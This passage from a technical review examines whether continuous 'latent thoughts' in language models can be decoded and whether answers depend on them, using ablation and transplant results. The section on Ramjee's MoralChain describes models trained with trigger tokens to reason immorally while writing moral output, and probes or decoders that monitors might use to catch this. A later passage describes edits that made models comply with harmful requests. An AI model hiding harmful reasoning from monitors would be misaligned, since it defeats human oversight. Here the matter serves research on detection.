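| 20 | 59.1% | 62.6% |

After one step, the model answers correctly on at least 20% of problems where the decoded equations end in a wrong answer. Ouali and colleagues point out that the model was trained to answer from such rough estimates, whereas the decoder turns many of them into wrong chains of equations.

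On those problems, the model may be relying partly on the question itself. But the same base model solves only 35.0% when it learns to answer without reasoning, so the rough thought probably helps too, even allowing for FLaRe's extra training data. If so, the model is using information in the thought that the decoder can't correctly translate into text. Another 19 denoising steps improve the decoded text by 26 points but the model's answers by only 2.4.

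### Searching for traces without a trained decoder

Continuous thoughts can be readable even when the model wasn't trained with a decoding loss. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for reasoning traces in models such as Coconut. On logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers without their thoughts. Where the thoughts were necessary, the researchers could decode the reference solution for up to 65–93% of the problems the models got right.

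They also developed a method that doesn't need the reference solution, which Ouali and colleagues describe as an explicit search over candidate traces. It found a verified trace for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the incorrect ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models largely encode interpretable processes, and that whether a thought can be interpreted is a signal of whether the answer is right.

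This evidence weakens the case that a decoding loss is needed to make thoughts decodable, at least for short arithmetic. It has the same limits as the other evidence in this section, because a search can find a trace that fits the thoughts even if the answer doesn't depend on that trace. Each additional candidate also makes a match more likely. A match rate is more informative when we know how often the same search succeeds on a model whose thoughts don't contribute to its answers, such as the filler-token model of Aswal and colleagues.

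But a search has one advantage over a trained decoder: when it finds nothing, the reader at least learns that there is no account of the answer. SELR's decoder, by contrast, wrote three tidy equations for Tom's ship although the model answered 2. Unfortunately, searches fail mostly on wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful.

### Detecting misaligned reasoning with probes

All of these tests concern honest attempts to solve a problem. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asks whether thoughts reveal harmful reasoning when the output looks harmless. His benchmark, MoralChain, has 12,000 social situations, each with five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning written by GPT-4o. He trained GPT-2 on them with Coconut's curriculum.

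Two special tokens in the prompt control the behaviour. An arming trigger calls for immoral reasoning, and a release trigger allows immoral output, but only when the arming trigger is also there. GPT-4o judged the outputs on 1,000 test situations:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Output in the training data | Moral outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
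| Arming | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

When given only the arming trigger, the model learned to reason immorally and then behave well. To detect this, Ramjee trained a linear probe for each of the six thoughts, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in that thought into a probability. The probes were trained to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither, where the outputs are almost equally moral. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% on the first thought to 58.3% on the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee calls this pattern "plan then suppress" and recommends that monitors concentrate on the early thoughts.

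A simpler explanation is that the probe detects only a trace of the arming trigger. In both the training and the test comparison, only one side has that token in the prompt, so such a probe would transfer just as well. The trace might be strongest in the first thought, which comes right after the prompt. The outputs don't rule this out, because the model can attend to both triggers while it writes and doesn't have to get its instructions from the thoughts. A useful control would be a third token that appears in prompts equally often but doesn't affect the reasoning.

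Ramjee did not test a text decoder, and he designed the experiment so that nobody would have to interpret the thoughts. A probe tests for one thing chosen beforehand, and training it requires examples of the behaviour. A decoder could in principle reveal something that nobody had thought to look for. MoralChain would be a good benchmark for testing this, because it contains written reasoning of both kinds. Someone could train a decoder on the moral chains alone and then apply it to thoughts from prompts with the arming trigger. If the output were ordinary moral reasoning, the text would look harmless to a monitor even though a linear probe flags the same thoughts.

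## Evidence from training with and without the loss

Decoded text shows what a trained model's thoughts contain, but not how much of that content comes from the decoding loss. To find out, researchers train the same model twice on the same data, once with the loss and once without, and compare the two on new problems. If nothing else differs between the runs, any difference too large to be chance must come from the loss.

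Studies usually compare the accuracy of models trained with and without the loss. Higher accuracy with the loss shows that it helps the model solve problems, but not that the model uses the content the decoder reads to reach its answers. The loss adjusts the weights of the whole reasoner, so it can improve answers in ways that don't involve the decoded text.

### Collapse of unsupervised thoughts

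Wei and colleagues trained Coconut with one to five thoughts, each made of two vectors. Accuracy generally improved up to four thoughts. With five, training became unstable, and a failed run ended at 12.5% accuracy. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the two models on which they ran Coconut, both score higher than that when trained to answer directly without reasoning (19.1% and 28.8%).

To see what had happened to the thoughts, they measured the average distance between pairs of the N latent vectors:

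D = 2/(N(N−1)) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j

They also measured how far the vectors lay from the vocabulary centre, the average of all the token embeddings. Distances depend on vector length, so the last column of this table gives the distances as rough angles, calculated as if every vector in a run lay at the average distance from the centre.

| Coconut with five thoughts | Distance between vectors | Distance from the centre | Approximate angle between vectors |
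|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 28.34 | 28.34 | 60° |
| Failed run | 4.21 | 39.39 | 6° |
| With SIM-CoT's step loss | 32.81 | 29.80 | 67° |

In the failed run, the vectors had drifted away from the embeddings and become almost identical. When decoded through the LM head, they gave mostly numbers, and the plus and minus signs had nearly disappeared, so later computation could get little information from them about what to do with the numbers.

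Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of supervision for individual steps. A step loss should prevent it, because identical thoughts can't decode into different equations. But the normal run in the first row had no decoding loss either, and its vectors were nearly as far apart as those trained with one. Coconut can therefore keep five thoughts distinct without the loss, at least sometimes. To measure how much the loss helps, we would need the failure rates with and without it, which the paper doesn't report. Its comparison of models with up to eight thoughts uses the best performance in each configuration, so it may omit failed runs.

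A large distance also isn't evidence of reasoning. Random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so they would be farther apart by this measure than the thoughts in any of the three runs. The distances are useful for detecting a collapse, but they don't show what thoughts that haven't collapsed contain.

### Accuracy with SIM-CoT's step loss

The loss also raises accuracy when the run without it has not collapsed. This table gives the share of GSM8K test problems that each model solved after training on GSM8k-Aug:

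| Model and method | Without the step loss | With the step loss | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The step loss produces large gains on Coconut and much smaller ones on CODI. With GPT-2, it adds 8.2 points to Coconut's score, or about 108 of the 1,319 test problems, which puts it above written reasoning. It adds 0.6 points to CODI's score, or eight problems, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points on each score. Wei and colleagues report one score per setting, without the variation across repeated runs.

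The CODI baseline also varies between papers. Shen and colleagues originally reported 43.7% on GPT-2 and 55.6% on LLaMA-3.2-1B, but Wei and colleagues, following the same settings, got 42.0% and 52.7%. With the step loss added, their GPT-2 model still scores lower than the original CODI, and their LLaMA model scores only half a point higher. Comparing their own runs with and without the loss is fairer, since both come from the same code. But a single gain of 0.6 or 3.4 points is weak evidence when two groups training the same method got scores 1.7 and 2.9 points apart.

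Other baselines vary just as much. For written reasoning on a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Wei and colleagues report 58.4%, Shen and colleagues 61.6%, Ouali and colleagues 62.5%, and Zhao and colleagues 64.1%. Coconut scores between 30.8% and 36.1% in the three papers that ran it on models of this size. The papers differ in how long they train, whether they adjust all the weights, and which version of the model they start from, so comparing methods across papers provides little evidence about the decoding loss.

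Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to three other sets of arithmetic problems: MultiArith, SVAMP and GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the GSM8K problems. For Coconut on LLaMA-3.2-1B, average accuracy rose by 9.0 points, but nearly all of that came from MultiArith, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 87.7%. Accuracy on SVAMP changed by only 0.2 points. For CODI, the average gain was between 0.3 and 1.0 points at every model size.

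The step loss also doesn't close the gap to written reasoning on the larger models. With CODI and the step loss, the gap is 0.1 points on GPT-2, 2.3 on the 1-billion-parameter model, 9.2 on the 3-billion one and 7.6 on the 8-billion one. All four models are small by current standards, and the training data consists of short rows of equations, so the results don't show what the loss would do for a large model reasoning in prose.

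### Larger auxiliary decoders

The benefit of SIM-CoT's loss depends heavily on the decoder. Wei and colleagues kept the 1-billion-parameter reasoner and CODI's training but changed the size of the auxiliary decoder:

| Auxiliary decoder | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | 50.4% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 56.8% |

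All three decoders learn to produce the same written steps, so access to the text isn't enough for a gain, and the thoughts must also receive a useful gradient from the decoding loss. Where there is no gain, Wei and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the decoder's representations and the reasoner's, which an extra layer connecting the two models could introduce.

Another possible explanation is that a stronger decoder works out more of the step itself, so the thought doesn't have to contain as much of it. The two explanations predict different step losses. A mismatched decoder would produce the steps poorly, so its loss would stay high, whereas a decoder that worked out the steps itself would have a low loss even if the thoughts were uninformative. Wei and colleagues report only answer accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

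In FLaRe, a larger decoder has the opposite effect. When Ouali and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned decoder of 1 billion parameters with one of 3 billion, the accuracy of the direct reading rose from 40.8% to 47.1%. But no gradient from FLaRe's decoder reaches the reasoner. The effect of decoder size on accuracy seems to depend on how the decoder is used in training, so neither result should be taken as a general rule about decoders.

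### SELR without its decoding loss

Zhao and colleagues ran two ablations on arithmetic. In the single-stage version of SELR, they removed the full-chain loss, leaving only the answer loss, so this ablation directly compares training with and without a decoding loss. In the two-stage version, they removed the single-step loss from the first stage but kept the full-chain loss in the second. Both models still learn to decode their thoughts in the second stage, so this ablation tests whether tying thoughts to steps early in training helps.

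| Training of SELR on LLaMA-3.2-1B | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, answer and decoding losses | 35.03% | 46.33% | 8.04% | 70.00% |
| One stage, answer loss only | 33.97% | 40.33% | 7.73% | 64.44% |
| Two stages, full method | 42.46% | 49.67% | 9.78% | 81.67% |
| Two stages, no step loss in the first | 37.98% | 52.67% | 8.34% | 76.11% |
| Two stages, each step equally likely to be drawn | 37.30% | 46.00% | 8.34% | 76.11% |

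In the single-stage comparison, the decoding loss adds 1.06 points on GSM8K, or 14 problems. The gains on SVAMP and MultiArith are larger, but those test sets are much smaller. The SVAMP percentages fit a set of 300 problems, on which six points are 18 problems. All four scores are higher with the loss, so it probably helps a little, but far less than SIM-CoT's loss helps Coconut.

In the two-stage version, leaving out the early step loss lowers accuracy on GSM8K by 4.5 points but raises it on SVAMP by three. SVAMP problems need only about 1.2 steps on average, while the final model always produces six thoughts, and a model that has learned to give each thought its own step may handle the extra thoughts badly. This is plausible because, in another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a version trained with exactly one thought per step throughout solved 58.3% of the SVAMP problems when it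 produced one thought at test time and 26.3% when it produced five. The SVAMP difference is only nine problems, though, so it may also be chance.

The last row of the table complicates the case for the step loss further. When Zhao and colleagues drew all steps equally often instead of favouring the later ones, the model scored 37.30% on GSM8K, slightly lower than the model with no step loss in the first stage. So the whole gain from the early step loss depends on which steps it covers most. If the benefit came simply from making every thought readable, an even draw should have kept more of it. The favoured steps are the ones closest to the answer, so the loss may help mainly by training the model to compute late results. (The two ablated models also have identical scores on GSM-Hard and MultiArith, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

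Zhao and colleagues compared average scores over six benchmarks of questions about images. The untrained base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, scored 62.86%. Training with the answer loss alone lowered this to 61.50%, while the three versions with a decoding loss scored between 63.31% and 63.72%. They infer that making thoughts explainable leads the model to better representations.

However, the answer-only model was never trained on the written reasoning in the training data. A decoding loss adds a lot of this text. A model fine-tuned to write its reasoning in the same format produces about 219 tokens per question. Zhao and colleagues argue that the text can't be the source of the gain, because that fine-tuned model scored only 61.25%. But they attribute its low score to the rigid format required for its answers. SELR doesn't have to answer in that format, so the text could still have helped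 it. A better control would train the model to write the reasoning from the image and the question in a separate pass, and to answer from thoughts that no decoder reads.

### LOTUS with and without readable thoughts

Fan and colleagues' ablation is the most informative of these because they measured both accuracy and readability. They trained the 3-billion-parameter LOTUS model with the answer loss alone, with the step loss through the LM head, and with the step loss through an auxiliary decoder (LOTUS-aux). For each version, they also applied an output head (the decoder's head for LOTUS-aux) directly to the finished vectors and counted how often the correct token of the written step ranked first.

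| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K | Correct token ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| Answer loss and step loss through the LM head | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| Answer loss and step loss through an auxiliary decoder | 69.9% | 12.4% |

The step loss through the LM head makes the vectors more than seven times as readable but adds only 6.7 points of accuracy. Without it, the model still solves 63.3% of the problems, slightly more than CODI does at the same size with SIM-CoT's step loss. The base model solves 38.3% without reasoning, so most of the improvement comes from the looped architecture and the rest of the training recipe, which starts from a model that can already write its steps. The vectors trained only on the answer must contain useful information that the LM head can't decode.

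LOTUS-aux answers as accurately as LOTUS, even though its output head recovers the correct token at only 12.4% of positions. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't require vectors that the output head can read equally well. LOTUS-aux's own decoder reads the blocks much more accurately, so they contain the content in a format that the output head mostly can't read.

When Fan and colleagues replaced the step loss with CODI's distillation, which acts at a single position before the answer, accuracy was 64.4%, only 1.1 points above the answer-only model. A text-derived signal at one position was therefore not enough to match the step loss. But the step loss covers every token of every step, so the two methods differ in the amount of supervision as well as in whether the thoughts become readable.

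A model trained on the step loss alone ranked the correct token first only 9.1% of the time, even though the step loss trains it to do this. Fan and colleagues explain that the answer loss is needed to coordinate the blocks. It seems at least as likely that this run failed to train, in which case it provides little evidence about what each loss contributes.

The step loss also can't make up for too little computation. A LOTUS model trained on both losses solved only 14.6% of the problems with two rounds of processing instead of six. Cutting each block from 25 vectors to one lowered accuracy to 49.7%, because a single vector could represent only the first token of its step.

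### The LM head against an auxiliary decoder

On smaller models, the choice between the LM head and an auxiliary decoder matters more. Fan and colleagues trained each version three times, and this table gives the mean and standard deviation on GSM8K:

| Model | LOTUS (LM head) | LOTUS-aux (auxiliary decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1 ± 0.7% | 35.5 ± 4.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 57.3 ± 0.2% | 55.4 ± 0.2% |
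| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 70.0 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 0.9% |

Both versions learn from the same written steps and use the same looped architecture, so the 8.6-point deficit on GPT-2 comes from how the loss reaches the thoughts. The loss schedule also differs, but each version uses the schedule that worked better for it on the largest model.

The 4.5-point spread on GPT-2 also conflicts with the idea that a decoder stabilises training. SIM-CoT's decoder seems to protect Coconut from collapse, but a similar decoder makes LOTUS on GPT-2 less reliable than the LM head does. Adding CODI's distillation to LOTUS-aux on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA lowered the mean to 50.6% and widened the spread to 4.7 points. Wei and colleagues report only one score for each large decoder, so with variation of this size, the lower accuracy they found could also be partly due to chance.

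### Better reconstruction and worse answers in FLaRe

If answers improved because the thoughts became decodable, better decoding should go with higher accuracy. Ouali and colleagues could test this directly because FLaRe builds its code before the reasoning model learns to use it. They trained 66 autoencoders, measured how often each one reproduced an unseen chain exactly, and trained a reasoning model on each autoencoder's codes. The correlation between the rate of exact reconstruction and the accuracy of the decoded reading was −0.12.

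A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation, so reconstruction was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. The figure pools nine sets of experiments that changed different things, including the size of the code, the corruption, the decoder and the training data, and it could hide stronger relationships within a set. The experiments on code size show one:

| Code (slots × numbers per slot) | Chains reproduced exactly | Direct reading | Decoded reading |
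|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 256 | 93.7% | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| 8 × 512 | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 8 × 768 | 96.4% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 16 × 512 | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 × 512 | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

The first row shows that a code can be too small, but beyond eight slots every improvement in reconstruction comes with a large loss of accuracy. With 32 slots, the accuracy of the direct reading falls below the 35.0% that the same base model reaches without any thoughts.

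Corrupting the codes during training made the autoencoder slightly worse at reproducing the chains but improved the direct reading. Without corruption, the autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the chains and the direct reading scored 43.8%. With all three kinds of corruption, the figures were 96.8% and 47.1%.

These results don't carry over directly to SIM-CoT, SELR or LOTUS. FLaRe's reconstruction score is measured on codes that the encoder made from a correct chain, but the reasoning model has to generate its codes from the question. In the other methods, the decoding loss applies to thoughts that the reasoner produced, so the loss would rise if the reasoner couldn't generate the thought it needed. FLaRe does show that a low reconstruction loss on reference chains isn't evidence that a system reasons well.

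FLaRe's self-training stage compares the losses more directly. Dropping the new codes, which come from the model's own verified chains, barely changed the direct reading (59.0% instead of 59.1%), while dropping the answer loss lowered it to 55.1%. Training towards the new decodable codes thus added almost nothing to the answers at this stage, although codes from the first stage stayed in the training mix in both cases.

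### Where a gain in accuracy can come from

Adding a decoding loss improves accuracy in most of the comparisons, and by a lot for Coconut. This is consistent with the idea that a model trained with the loss puts useful steps into its thoughts and then answers from them. But a decoding loss does several things at once, and a gain could come from its other effects.

The decoding loss acts as a regulariser, restricting what the model can learn in a way that helps on new problems. For example, it keeps thoughts from collapsing into copies of one another. Any loss that gave the thoughts different and stable targets might do the same, even if the targets didn't describe the solution. Ouali and colleagues use regularisation to explain one of their results. When they trained FLaRe's decoder to write English as well as equations, the direct reading improved from 48.6% to 50.7% and the decoded one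 from 55.6% to 61.3%. The decoder can take most of the added wording from the question, so having that wording in its thoughts is unlikely to have helped the model answer. Ouali and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the second loss, which they say gave the code a structure that was easier for the reasoning model to learn.

A decoding loss also gives the model far more text to learn from. Coconut's last stage trains on the answer alone, whereas SIM-CoT keeps all the steps in the loss until the end. CODI already trains the network on the written steps when it acts as the teacher. If the extra text explains the gains, adding the step loss should help Coconut more than CODI. It does. Coconut gains 8.2 points and CODI 0.6 on GPT-2, and they gain 9.0 and 3.4 on LLaMA-3.2-1B. But Coconut also started lower and is prone to collapse, so the pattern could have other causes.

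Rich supervision doesn't have to make thoughts decodable, either. KaVa trains its thoughts to match a compressed copy of the internal state that a teacher builds while reading written steps, and has no loss for turning the thoughts back into text. In the comparison by Ouali and colleagues, it scores 56.5% on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 65.7% on the 3-billion-parameter one. CODI with SIM-CoT's step loss scores 56.1% and 62.3%. The numbers come from different papers, which makes them harder to compare, but they are no evidence that decodability is necessary for this level of accuracy.

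In Yuan and colleagues' ReLAT, a reconstruction loss improved the answers although the model answered without the thoughts, so the gain came from changes to the weights. The same could happen in SIM-CoT or SELR, where the decoding loss also changes the weights that the model uses to answer.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a few latent positions that the decoder can read but that neither the answer nor the ordinary thoughts can attend to, and applying the decoding loss only there. The model would receive the same text and extra training, but it couldn't use the decoded vectors to answer. If accuracy rose as much as with the usual loss, the gain would have to come from the shared weights. If most of the gain disappeared, that would be good evidence that the loss helps by changing the thoughts themselves, although the answer could still depend on a part of them that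 the decoder doesn't read.

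## Evidence from altering the thoughts

To test whether a model relies on its continuous thoughts, researchers have removed them, added noise to them, pushed them in chosen directions and replaced them with thoughts from other problems, while keeping the question and the model's weights the same. If the answer stays the same, the model could do without whatever the change removed. If the answer changes, the model may have lost information it was using, or the altered vector may be so unlike anything in training that the later computation breaks down.

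A change to the specific answer that the inserted thoughts imply is therefore much better evidence of reliance than a change to just any other answer. Suppose we give a model the watermelon problem with 120 melons, but insert the thoughts it produced for a version with 200. If it answers 35, which is correct for 200 melons, it almost certainly used the inserted thoughts, because a broken computation would rarely produce 35.

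### Zero vectors and average vectors

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, shows how much damage an unnatural vector can do. The experiment uses Qwen3-14B, a language model that Kshirsagar trained to write a five-part explanation of a chess position and then a move. Coconut's curriculum replaced the first two parts of the explanation with four continuous thoughts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, with better ones earning more. This table gives the share of legal moves on 100 test positions when different vectors fill the four thought positions:

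| Content of the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| The average of thoughts from 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors as long as that average | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (the positions are gone) | 44% | 57% |
| The embedding of a padding token | 39% | 53% |
| Zero vectors | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with the average vector doesn't hurt performance, even though that vector is the same for every board and so contains nothing about the position in play. The model seems to need vectors of roughly the usual size in those places, whatever they contain, and its training included no zero vectors. The last row is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts are indispensable. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests on 1,000 positions with the final model, removing or padding the thoughts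 caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance. The average and random vectors still made no detectable difference.

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shapes the weights during training and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as a scratchpad. The experiment supports this only for the legality of moves. The model still writes the other three parts of its explanation before it moves, so it can examine the board in words. The share of legal moves can stay the same if the thoughts influence which legal move the model picks.

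Removing thoughts can lower a model's accuracy for reasons other than the loss of the information they carry. When Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. But GPT-2 solved 16.5% of such problems when Hao and colleagues trained it to answer without any reasoning, so missing information probably can't explain the whole drop. By the end of its curriculum, Coconut no longer trains the model to answer without thoughts, so an input without them is unfamiliar.

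### Removing thoughts from logic and arithmetic problems

Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from four kinds of GPT-2 model, each trained separately on arithmetic and on logic problems that require following links through a graph. One kind was a Coconut variant whose curriculum sometimes jumped to a different stage. Another was their control with learned filler tokens, and there they removed the tokens.

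| GPT-2 model | Logic, with thoughts | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with a mixed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On logic, only the mixed-curriculum model clearly does worse without its thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI lose a lot of accuracy without theirs, but the mixed-curriculum model improves by 8.3 points, to 39.1%. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, since its training kept returning to stages with more written text and its accuracy is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model that always writes them. If so, the improvement shows that written steps work better than its thoughts, but the thoughts may still have been useful.

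Other studies find the same difference between tasks. According to Ouali and colleagues, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that removing thoughts from Coconut and CODI changed accuracy little, especially on logic problems. Li and colleagues set one thought at a time to zero. This changed around 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K for several of their models, but mostly under 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When they stopped the latent reasoning early and had the model answer at once, the share of questions solved levelled off after a few thoughts on CommonsenseQA but often kept rising up to the sixth thought on GSM8K.

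Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the disagreement about whether models need their thoughts. If a model can answer in a single pass, as it apparently can on many of the logic and everyday questions, removing the thoughts has little effect on accuracy. Arithmetic with several steps is harder to do in a single pass.

But results also differ on arithmetic, even for the same method. Ouali and colleagues ran a Coconut model based on Llama-3.2-1B with 0 to 12 thoughts, and its accuracy stayed flat, while Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 model lost 28 points. Either the base model or the training recipe could explain the difference, since both varied. Li and colleagues found that answers changed less often in stronger base models, which points towards the base model. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which studies models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, removing all the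 thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers.

An answer that survives removal doesn't prove that the thoughts had no influence while they were there, because a network can have several ways of computing the same result. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used causal tracing. They run the model on one problem and record its internal states, then run it on another problem with a different answer, and finally repeat the second run with some of the first run's states copied in. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first run's output, the recovery is

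recovery = 1 − D_copied / D_second

A recovery of 1 means the copied states fully restore the first answer, and 0 means they have no effect. On logic tasks, copying the states at the thought positions restored nothing, so the thoughts weren't a hidden backup. On arithmetic tasks, copying the state at a single thought position had a small effect, but copying the states at all of them together restored the output of Coconut and CODI better than copying any other group of positions.

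This is good evidence that arithmetic answers depend on what happens at the thought positions, but it doesn't show that they depend on the thought vectors, because the copied states include everything the layers compute at those positions. The filler-token model also recovered well from copies in its later layers, although it feeds no thoughts back.

### Swapping thoughts between questions

Swapping in a thought from another question avoids most of the damage that zero vectors cause, because the replacement is a vector the model naturally produces. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason both in writing and with five Coconut thoughts. They swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

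| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Accuracy with thoughts, before and after the swap | Answers changed: written | Answers changed: thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

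Replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning from elsewhere severely damages its answers, but replacing its continuous thoughts in the same way hardly affects accuracy. The replacement thoughts change between 8% and 23% of the answers, about as often for the better as for the worse. Zhang and colleagues infer that the base model does the reasoning directly and the thoughts add at most a weak bias.

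That conclusion may be too broad, because the models learned to use thoughts by training on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, but were tested on exam questions. Many exam questions ask for facts that a model either knows or doesn't, so thoughts trained on logical deductions may not have helped much. Swapping thoughts between arithmetic problems would be a better test of whether Coconut can make a model depend on its thoughts.

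*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports such a transplant for models trained on arithmetic, but doesn't name the model that produced the result. Inserting another problem's complete set of thoughts changed 2.5% of the answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The paper nevertheless calls this effective "plan transfer", citing a directional score of 48.3% for thoughts and 30.0% for written reasoning, without defining the score. Whatever the score measures, a plan that changes only 2.5% of the answers has little control over them. The transplant also changed fewer answers than removing the thoughts did, as we would expect if much of the effect of removal comes from giving the model unfamiliar input.

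### Pushing a thought in a chosen direction

Small, targeted edits can have larger effects than a transplant. In the same paper, rotating an early thought towards a thought from a similar training problem changed 21.5% of the answers, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. The paper presents these results as evidence that the thoughts have a functional role.

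The edits show that thoughts can influence answers, but not that they normally do. Following the gradient finds the direction with the most effect, even if the model never uses it on real problems. A comparison with random edits of the same size would at least show whether the direction matters, but the paper doesn't report one.

Aswal and colleagues did include random edits. For each thought position, they found the directions to which the answer loss was most sensitive, collected them in a matrix B, and rescaled that part of the thought h by a factor α:

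h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

At α = 0 the edit deletes the sensitive directions, and at large α it amplifies them. The control applied the same edit to an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions lowered the accuracy of every model, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Amplification was much less informative, because amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying sensitive ones. On logic, deletion did no harm. But in Coconut and the filler-token model, strongly amplifying the sensitive directions changed more answers than strongly amplifying random ones, so thoughts that a model doesn't need can still affect its answers when amplified enough.

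Ouali and colleagues added random noise to the models' thoughts and looked for the largest of several noise levels that lowered accuracy on validation questions by at most two points. For Coconut, the noise vector at that level was twice as long as the thought vector, and test accuracy fell from 36.0% to 33.8%. For CODI, it was half as long, and test accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.6%. So on these Llama models, the exact content of the thoughts seems to matter more for CODI than for Coconut.

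Zhang and colleagues compared edits to thoughts with edits to written reasoning. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then changed the hidden vectors just enough that the probe classified a harmful request as harmless. GPT-4o judged whether the model then complied. On the two LLaMA models, edits to the written reasoning worked on 50% and 58% of the requests, and edits to the thoughts on 5% and 0%. The difference was small on Qwen 2.5, where edits to the written reasoning worked on 12% and edits to the thoughts on 10%.

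This comparison may understate the influence of thoughts. An experimenter can edit many more positions in a written chain than in five thoughts. Harmfulness is also a property of the request, which remains in the input, so the model could detect it without the thoughts.

### FLaRe's twin test

Ouali and colleagues designed a test in which each inserted thought is natural and implies a specific answer. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9\*2=18 and 18+3=21. A twin question makes Ann 8, so the steps become 8\*2=16 and 16+3=19. The researchers run the model on the twin question, save its thought, and insert it when the model answers the original question. An answer of 19 counts as following the inserted thought, 21 counts as keeping the original answer, and anything else counts as neither.

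They changed only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in a single step. They also required every result to stay a whole number and excluded pairs in which the new number or the new answer already appeared in the original solution. This left 824 pairs from the GSM8K test set. All the models are versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The last column counts only pairs for which the model solves both questions when its thoughts are not altered.

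| Model | Follows the inserted reasoning | Gives neither answer | Keeps the original answer | Follows, if it solves both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |

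The gap between written reasoning and FLaRe in the first column is partly an artefact, because the model with written reasoning receives the correct steps for the twin, while the other models receive their own thoughts about it, which are often wrong. When FLaRe's answer was neither the twin's nor the original, the model had also got the twin wrong on its own in 98% of cases after stage 1 and 96% after stage 2. It may well have followed the wrong thought to a wrong answer. Counting how often the answer matches the model's own answer to the twin, right or wrong, would test this.

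The last column corrects for wrong thoughts, but it includes at most 43% of the pairs for stage 1 and 49% for stage 2, because the pairs in which FLaRe follows a correct thought can't outnumber all the pairs in which it follows. All 824 pairs could be used if FLaRe's encoder compressed the correct steps for each twin into a code. FLaRe would then receive the same reasoning as the model that writes its steps. These codes wouldn't be unnatural inputs, since FLaRe's training already includes reading them.

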